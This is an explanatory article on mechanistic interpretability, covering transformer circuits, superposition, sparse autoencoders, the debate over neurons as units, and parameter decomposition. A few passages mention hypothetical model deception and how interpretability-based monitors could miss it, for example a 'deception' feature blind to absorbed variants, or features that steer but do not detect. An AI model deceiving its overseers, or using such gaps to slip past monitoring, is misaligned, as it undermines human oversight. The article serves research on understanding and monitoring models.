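# Finding the representations and mechanisms that matter most to a language model's behaviour

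## What there is to find inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary by how well it would continue that text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. Developers choose the training procedure but not the steps by which the finished model recalls a capital city or turns down a request, because those steps are encoded in billions of numerical weights that training adjusts a little at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover these steps by studying the model's output and by examining and altering its internal computation.

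Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value of a network, which is possible in few other sciences. They argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. Most of the numbers recorded while a model produces an answer have little to do with that answer, and none of them is labelled, so a researcher can print them all out and still not understand how the model produced it.

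### One prompt, from first token to last score

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". So does GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyses the model's internals on sentences of this type and explains in some detail how the model predicts the name.

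The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, the fixed units of the model's vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The fourteen tokens in this prompt are thirteen words and a comma. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a learned vector for the token to another for its position. The result is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that the model updates from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put this vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

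The streams pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

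Every step is an addition, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the components have added. Much of the field's method depends on this, because researchers can split the final vector into contributions and ask where each one came from. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one place, in the stream or inside a block, while processing one token.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several attention heads working side by side, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and therefore 144 in all. For every token $t$ a head computes three short vectors, a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted mixture of values into the current token's stream:

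$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the short vectors and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. The weights $A$ determine where the head reads from, while the values and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can study the two separately.

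In the Mary sentence, some heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At the final "to", a different group of heads reads that signal and alters the queries of a third group, the name mover heads, so that they attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the 144 heads to the task, in seven classes. Some of the 26 lower the score of the correct name, and others are inactive unless an experimenter disables the usual name movers.

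An MLP works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and uses a second matrix to return the list to the original length: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. MLPs often recall facts, but their role in the Mary sentence is unclear, even though Wang and colleagues' study of it is one of the field's most thorough. The model still did the task well when they disabled any single MLP after the first, but failed when they disabled all of those together. They left the reason for future work.

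After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. Much of the work in this field consists of explaining such gaps.

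### Why researchers stopped reading neurons one by one

Some neurons in image-recognition networks stand for one thing, such as those researchers have found that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A neuron that responds to several different things is called polysemantic.

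Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. An activation of $n$ numbers is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. A neuron is the special case where the pattern has a single non-zero entry. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender were a direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi_i$, that the product $\phi_i^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and that $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$.

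The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. The coordinates inside an MLP, its neurons, do have special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

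*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering methods up to mid-2026, separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which some concepts have linear directions, from a strong version, on which all of them do. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can identify many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has several counterexamples, including representations that curve or spread over more than one dimension. The survey treats linearity as a useful approximation in some settings.

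Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

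Sharing the space this way makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring points on the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the two features further round. The network ends in a function that sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the −0.81s. The 0.31s remain as errors unless the network filters them out. Sparsity keeps these errors infrequent. If each feature is absent nine times in ten, independently of the others, then a feature that does occur will be the only one present about two times in three.

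If real models do the same, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because each neuron's axis overlaps with many feature directions, and reading neurons one by one is the wrong way to find features. This reasoning led researchers to use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. The case against studying individual neurons is also disputed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for almost all of an 8-billion-parameter model's behaviour on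 a grammar task with about 200 neurons.

Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still found no satisfying formal definition, and thought it unclear whether superposition describes how networks actually work or is just a useful way to think about them. In practice, most researchers use something like the definition that Barez and colleagues adopt, which experiments can at least test. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose presence both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it.

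### From case studies to automated search

Researchers were looking inside neural networks well before transformers existed. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and more elaborate patterns in deeper layers. The current research programme dates from 2020, when Chris Olah and co-workers published their "Circuits" articles, which treated an image network as a set of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language, using toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They found induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", these heads predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". The Mary-and-John circuit followed in 2022, in a model trained for general text rather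 than for the experiment. Researchers did all this work by hand, picking one behaviour, tracing it backwards from the logits, and devising a new experiment for each kind of head. From 2023 they began to automate parts of it, using an algorithm called ACDC to search for the relevant subset of components and language models to describe individual neurons. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders were extracting millions of features from models with billions of parameters. The automation remained partial. Sharkey and colleagues observe that ACDC finds which components matter for a task but not what they do, and doubt that automating every step of the existing procedure would yield satisfactory explanations.

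### Four tasks, and what scale does to them

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. They give a good reason not to rely on starting from human concepts and searching the network for them, which is that the network may use methods nobody thought to look for. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), for example, turned out to use Fourier transforms. Barez and colleagues lay out a similar workflow for people and automated tools together, and add a stage for ranking the candidate parts by importance, since no one can study them all. Finding the parts of a model that matter most therefore involves four tasks: proposing candidate units, ranking them by relevance to a behaviour, describing them, and checking what the search has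 missed.

The two surveys disagree about the main weakness. Sharkey and colleagues think it is decomposition, because a bad choice of parts affects every later step. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, are most concerned with evaluation. They complain that different methods report incompatible measures, and that much of the field relies on a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. These complaints are compatible, and both problems get worse with larger models.

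GPT-2 small's architecture defines its 144 attention heads, but researchers have to learn directions from data. A dictionary of directions for one layer usually has more parameters than the layer itself. Barez and colleagues report that training one elaborate type of dictionary that spans the layers can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. They call the same training intractable for frontier models.

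Ranking a model's parts by their effect on an answer is hard because there are so many to test. The direct test is to change a part's activation, run the model again and measure how far the output moves. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each of the 14 tokens in the Mary sentence takes 2,016 runs, which requires little compute. But OpenAI has trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, and testing each feature at just one position in one prompt would take 16 million runs of a far larger model. Gradients can quickly estimate the effects of all parts at once, but the estimate is only first-order and can be poor. Testing parts one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination, like the heads that take over when the name movers fail, and even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. Many recent models also split each MLP into "experts" and route each token to a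 few of them. Changing one layer can alter which experts run later, so the measured effect mixes the effect of the change itself with that of the new routing.

Nobody can write millions of descriptions by hand, and when a language model writes them, its systematic errors recur across the whole set. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of, for instance, 5%. For a million features, that is 50,000 descriptions. Each needs careful checking, because a description can fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly and still misstate what the feature does.

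Checking for what was missed is hardest, because there is no complete inventory to compare against. Wang and colleagues had only 144 attention heads to search, and the circuit they found still did not pass their most demanding tests. Their task was also easy to define. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for researchers' tendency to pick behaviours that are simple to study, which makes the method look more capable than it is. They note that attempts on arbitrary behaviours have gone less well. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours that worry people, such as a deception kept up over a long exchange, may run to thousands of tokens. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and to word negative findings to match. They advise that someone who has searched only the components with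 the top tenth of estimated effects should report finding no deception circuit among those components, rather than that the model has none.

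## Which units to look for: neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights

Ranking a model's neurons by importance always produces a ranking, whether or not neurons are the parts the model computes with, so researchers need to choose the unit first. They currently choose among the model's own neurons, the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the model's activations, and pieces of the weight matrices. SAEs were the usual choice from 2023 onwards. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability start-up, renewed the argument for neurons, and researchers still disagree about it.

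### What a good unit would have to be

Researchers have no agreed standard for what makes a good unit, but their complaints about existing units imply four requirements. Units should be sparse, so that only a few matter on any one input. They should be describable, so that a short phrase lets someone predict when a unit will be active and what it will do. They should be stable, so that a researcher who repeats the training from a different random start finds them again. And the model should use them, so that changing a unit changes what later layers compute.

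A unit can meet most of these requirements and still be useless. For example, the units could be the entries in a list of every sentence in the training corpus. Only one entry would be active at a time, each would have an exact description, and any two researchers would draw up the same list. But a model can handle sentences that weren't in the corpus, so it can't be working from such a list. A whole layer has the opposite problem. The model depends on it, and any two researchers would identify the same layer, but no short phrase describes what it does.

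### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns those strengths back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

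ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors, over a large sample of activations, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term penalizes a poor copy. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, discourages the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually keep the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Researchers work out what a feature stands for after training, from the text that activates it, rather than supplying a list of concepts in advance.

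Suppose an activation has three numbers, $h = (1.28, 1.54, 1.00)$, and the dictionary has five directions:

$$(0.6, 0.8, 0), \quad (0, 0, 1), \quad (0.8, -0.6, 0), \quad (-1, 0, 0), \quad (0, -0.6, -0.8)$$

Suppose $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ stands for French text and $(0, 0, 1)$ for legal text. If the biases are zero and the encoder measures how far $h$ extends along each direction, the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1, −1.28 and −1.72, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Keeping only the two largest gives $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)$, with a squared error of 0.01. We can now interpret the three numbers in $h$, which meant nothing separately, as "strongly French, somewhat legal". Real dictionaries are far larger. An early one, from 2023, rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

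The L1 penalty makes the strengths of real features too low, an effect known as shrinkage. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when the strengths are 1.9, 0.9 and 0, so the penalty removes the trivial third feature but also weakens the two real ones. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in a small artificial network by readjusting the strengths after training, and those of an L1 SAE rose by 22.5%. TopK SAEs avoid the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest scores, and in Bal's test their strengths barely moved. However, a feature whose score is never among the $k$ largest gets no training signal and goes dead. Designers add a second loss term to revive such features.

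### Where learned dictionaries go wrong

The SAE's loss doesn't measure whether the model uses the features, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that it does. Bal's artificial network stored 22 known features in eight dimensions, so the SAE's features could be compared with the true ones. A TopK SAE with 13 active features per input reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.0003, but recovered only 11% of the true directions. With four active features, the loss was 34 times as high, but the SAE recovered all 22. Each feature was present only 5% of the time, so a typical input contained about one. With 13 active features, many wrong combinations also reconstructed the activations well, and nobody knows the right number of active features for a language model.

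The dictionaries are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and reported in 2025 that about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in both runs. An unshared feature might still be real, since each run could find a different part of a larger set, but one run's dictionary is not a reliable inventory of what the model contains.

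Size changes the answer too. When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, a feature in the narrow one often breaks up into several. In the 2023 work on the 512-neuron layer, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, became three in a wider dictionary. This is feature splitting, and it would be harmless if it stopped somewhere. Leask and co-workers looked for a stopping point in 2025 by training a second SAE on the feature directions of an existing one. A feature for Einstein came apart into pieces for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also held information that smaller ones had missed altogether, so a small dictionary could be incomplete while the entries of a large one were still not elementary. They concluded that no dictionary size is canonical. (How large a dictionary has to be before it catches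 rare concepts is a matter of coverage.)

Absorption is harder to notice, because the damaged feature looks fine. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that begin with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". When "short" appears, both should be active at strength 1, giving a total L1 penalty of 2. A single merged direction, halfway between them, gives exactly the same reconstruction at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that also includes the S direction, and the general feature stays inactive on "short" while still working on other S-words. Bal credits Chanin and others with showing this in SAEs for real language models, and notes that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not fix it. A "deception" feature used as an alarm could therefore miss kinds of deception that have their own features.

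Bal also found features that matched a true direction closely but never fired when the concept was present. This happened for 17 of the 22 features in a badly trained SAE and for 2 in a well-trained one. Part of the cause is that a network can store two concepts as opposite directions. Researchers who ignore the sign will then credit one dictionary entry with finding both concepts, but the entry responds to only one of them because the encoder passes only positive scores. Pushing the activation backwards along that entry still produces the other concept, so a person could steer with a feature that is useless for monitoring. On GPT-2 small, Bal tried 83 concepts and found close matches for seven. One of the seven failed in this way, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

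Finally, the analysis misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with the output of a leading SAE made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that converting a loss into compute is difficult. The estimate is two years old, but the same caution still applies to any percentage change in loss. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a language model take the most compute.

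### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Neurons avoid several of these faults because no second network has to be trained to find them. They don't change with an SAE's random seed or dictionary size, and the model certainly computes with them. The objection to them has always been that each one means too many things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who originally helped to make that objection, withdraws it in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay's conclusion rests on several claims, and a reader could accept some without the others.

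In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread out over a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing one concept in neurons used for others, and it became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it was ordinary generalisation, because if the network had stored the car feature in the dog neurons, some later part of the network should recover it, and none does. He knows of no second published circuit with the right structure for superposition. The famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars has a similar explanation, since it was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

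Cammarata's correction removes one piece of evidence for superposition but doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues' toy network used superposition, so it is possible. The correction fits the point that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three further reasons for this. The features could be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, the network could represent them non-linearly, or it could combine parts without having features at all. Showing that neurons are the right units would take separate evidence.

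Cammarata offers some evidence from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on the architecture. With later, ordinary improvements to the design, and the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition account were right, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things to save room. Instead they became coarser, with one neuron for cars in general where a large version had several for particular kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay because it varies the amount of room, and a shortage of room is what should cause superposition. But it comes from an image classifier, and a language model has to deal with a far wider range of material.

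Another claim is that a neuron's several meanings are usually related. Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron first responds to one thing, then also to things closely related to it, and then to things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture looks arbitrary if you see it only at the end of training. However, a clever reader can find a link between almost any two phrases, so the meanings may only seem related. Cammarata partly guards against this by following the neuron through training, which shows that the intermediate step existed. A stronger test would be to ask raters to compare real neurons with random mixtures without telling them which are which.

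For language models, Cammarata gives figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They count poles, which need some explanation. In the MLPs of most recent models, neuron $i$ computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top h)\,(u_i^\top h)$$

and adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are learned vectors. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the factor on the left works as a gate. The factor on the right can have either sign, and the neuron therefore pushes the stream along $w_i$ or in the opposite direction. Each sign is a pole. In Cammarata's estimate roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 an automated project that he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

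Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons, because a neuron with a different function on each side scores as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A *Titanic* neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of that neuron's supposedly unrelated functions turned out to be predicting "boat" as the next word, which his tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

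The boldest claim, that interpretability as a whole has therefore become easier, drew the sharpest replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University, in the same news report, calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, just as a person can know what nearly every word in a legal code means and have no idea how a case will go. Cammarata says that some readers have taken the essay too far, and that how much combinations of neurons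 matter is an open question.

Combinations of neurons may matter a great deal. If a model identifies each fact by three neurons acting together, a thousand neurons give 166 million possible triples, so it could tell a huge number of facts apart even if every neuron had a single meaning. This would remove one of the reasons for expecting superposition. It would also mean that naming the neurons is easier than finding which combinations the model uses.

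### Goodfire's test on a 35-billion-parameter model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) gives quantitative evidence for using neurons as the units. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which routes each token to a few experts.

To test sparsity, they kept only the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. Loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 2.9%, so the weak activations together contribute little to predicting ordinary text. They could still have a large effect on a few rare passages, which an average over ordinary text can hide. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies here. The test doesn't show whether the remaining 7.8% are understandable.

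inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2% leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left intact. If the shared expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. inneratom-ai then repeated the measurement on 23 open models, fixing the rise in loss at the same 2.9%. In every family of ordinary (non-MoE) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater total number.

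| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the total when someone is trying to understand a model's computation, because nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one token of output. A single behaviour may need far fewer, and Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing one. But the table shows that a large model's general competence at text depends on many neurons. inneratom-ai also reported that, in two MoE models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from the router, which had already sorted the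 tokens. Goodfire's model may be different, because its routing depends less on which token it is handling.

Tigges and colleagues also redefined what it means for a neuron to do one thing. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike, and grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the rest. One neuron, for Colorado, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

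A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can have the same effect on the output in each case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which tend to be related to the fact but don't individually hold it.

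Goodfire's other figures are for descriptions of neurons, which an AI agent wrote after experimenting on each one. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because random text rarely resembles the passages where a neuron fires. If a neuron fires on Colorado, for example, hardly any random passage mentions it, so a judge given the vague description "places in the American West" would do nearly as well as one given the correct description. Testing on passages about Utah or Wyoming would distinguish the two descriptions.

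A description works even less well as a detector when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995, so about 98% of its detections would be false. The 95% figure shows that the descriptions are about the right subject, which the 2023 descriptions often were not, but it doesn't show how precise they are.

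The 73% figure comes from a harder test, in which the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage the simulated values repaired. To do well, a description has to predict both when the neuron activates and how strongly, and errors count more when they affect the model's predictions more. But 73% is a share of the most damage the method could repair, not of all the damage. If that ceiling were 80%, for instance, the simulation would repair 58% of the total. The figure also covers only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron has most of its influence. And because the test repairs one neuron at a time, it doesn't show how errors would accumulate if someone simulated thousands together.

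As a last test, the agent used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, but a description that left out a second kind of text the neuron responds to could pass the test just as easily.

All these results depend on what text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and suggests harder material, including jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. These requests are reasonable because people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody foresaw. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support from practical use. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part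 2*, individual neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Fully explaining the MLP neurons would still leave the residual stream unexplained. The stream has no neurons, so researchers would still have to find directions in it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the stream differs from the MLPs because every layer has to communicate through it, which creates much more pressure to compress. On this view, superposition in the MLPs as well would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. If that is right, Cammarata and the people who train SAEs on the residual stream have been studying different things, and both could be right about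 what they studied.

### Taking the weights apart

Neurons and SAE features both activate while the model runs. Weight decomposition, or parameter decomposition, tries to split the weights, which do the computing, into separate mechanisms. A mechanism may use many neurons and share them with other mechanisms, so it need not correspond to a single neuron or SAE feature.

Bushnaq, with Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, published a version in 2025 called stochastic parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

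$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ measures how far its input extends along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. The pieces must sum to the original weights, which rules out a replacement that behaves similarly but works differently inside. Because a matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form, the method favours those in which few pieces are necessary on any given input.

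To find out which are necessary, a small auxiliary network assigns each piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. The method then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c(x) = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Training adjusts the pieces and the importances so that the model's output hardly changes under this random weakening, while a penalty keeps the importances low. The randomness guards against a cheat. Two useless pieces might cancel each other out when both are fully present or both absent, but they won't when one is at 20% and the other at 70%. The model must do without the unimportant pieces in any mixture.

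In principle, splitting the weights into pieces is better than an SAE at finding units the model uses, because the pieces are made of the model's own weights and their importance is tested causally from the start. The approach also treats attention and MLP weights alike. Its drawbacks are a difficult training problem and an arbitrary limit on what one piece can be. A mechanism that reads several directions together is split into several pieces, which someone then has to recombine.

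Parameter decomposition has also lagged on scale. The 2025 demonstrations were on toy networks, a year after OpenAI had trained an SAE on GPT-4. Goodfire has since applied a later version, VPD, to a language model. Linsefors reports that it found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, and counts this as evidence against superposition there. If the MLPs had more mechanisms than neurons, a good decomposition should find more pieces than neurons. But a penalty for using many pieces could also lower the count by merging mechanisms that usually occur together or missing ones that seldom occur.

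## What it means for a part to matter to a behaviour

Once researchers have chosen a kind of unit, they need to find the ones that matter to the behaviour they are studying. "Matters" can mean that some information can be decoded from the unit, that the unit is active, or that it has high attribution, meaning a large effect as estimated from gradients. It can also mean that the unit is necessary for the behaviour, that it is sufficient to produce it, or that changing the unit's activity steers the model. Each of these can be true of a unit when others are false, so evidence for one doesn't establish the rest.

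### One small network, six answers

A network with two inputs is enough to pull the claims apart. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ each have the value 1 when a name occurs twice in the prompt and 0 when none does. A later unit adds them and cuts the total off at 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

On a prompt with a repeated name, $a = b = 1$ and $y = 1$. On a comparison prompt with no repeated name, all three are 0, and we use these values as the baseline.

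| Claim about $a$ | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information is decodable from it | Predict the repeated name from its value | Yes |
| It is active | Read its value | Yes, $a = 1$ |
| It has high attribution | Multiply its change by a gradient | 0, 1 or 0.5, depending on where one takes the gradient |
| It is necessary | Set it to 0 and leave $b$ at 1 | No, $y$ stays at 1 |
| It is sufficient | Start from $a = b = 0$ and set it to 1 | Yes, $y$ rises to 1 |
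| It can steer | Push it outside its usual range | Only downwards: $a = -1$ gives $y = 0$, but $a = 5$ leaves $y$ at 1 |

Decodability is the weakest of the six. Researchers usually test it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. But a probe detects correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and information can be present without any later layer using it. For example, if a third unit $c$ copied $a$ but fed into nothing, a probe would read the repeated name from $c$ perfectly, and $c$ would be active on every relevant prompt, yet no change to $c$ could affect $y$.

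Many active features also seem to do little. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) studied SAE dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Of the 1,048,576 features in the largest dictionary, 249,566 were active more than once in 10,000 tokens, but only 1,427 had attribution above a fixed threshold. Sarkar and Deka set this threshold so that 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary would pass. That choice is arbitrary, and a looser threshold would let many more features through.

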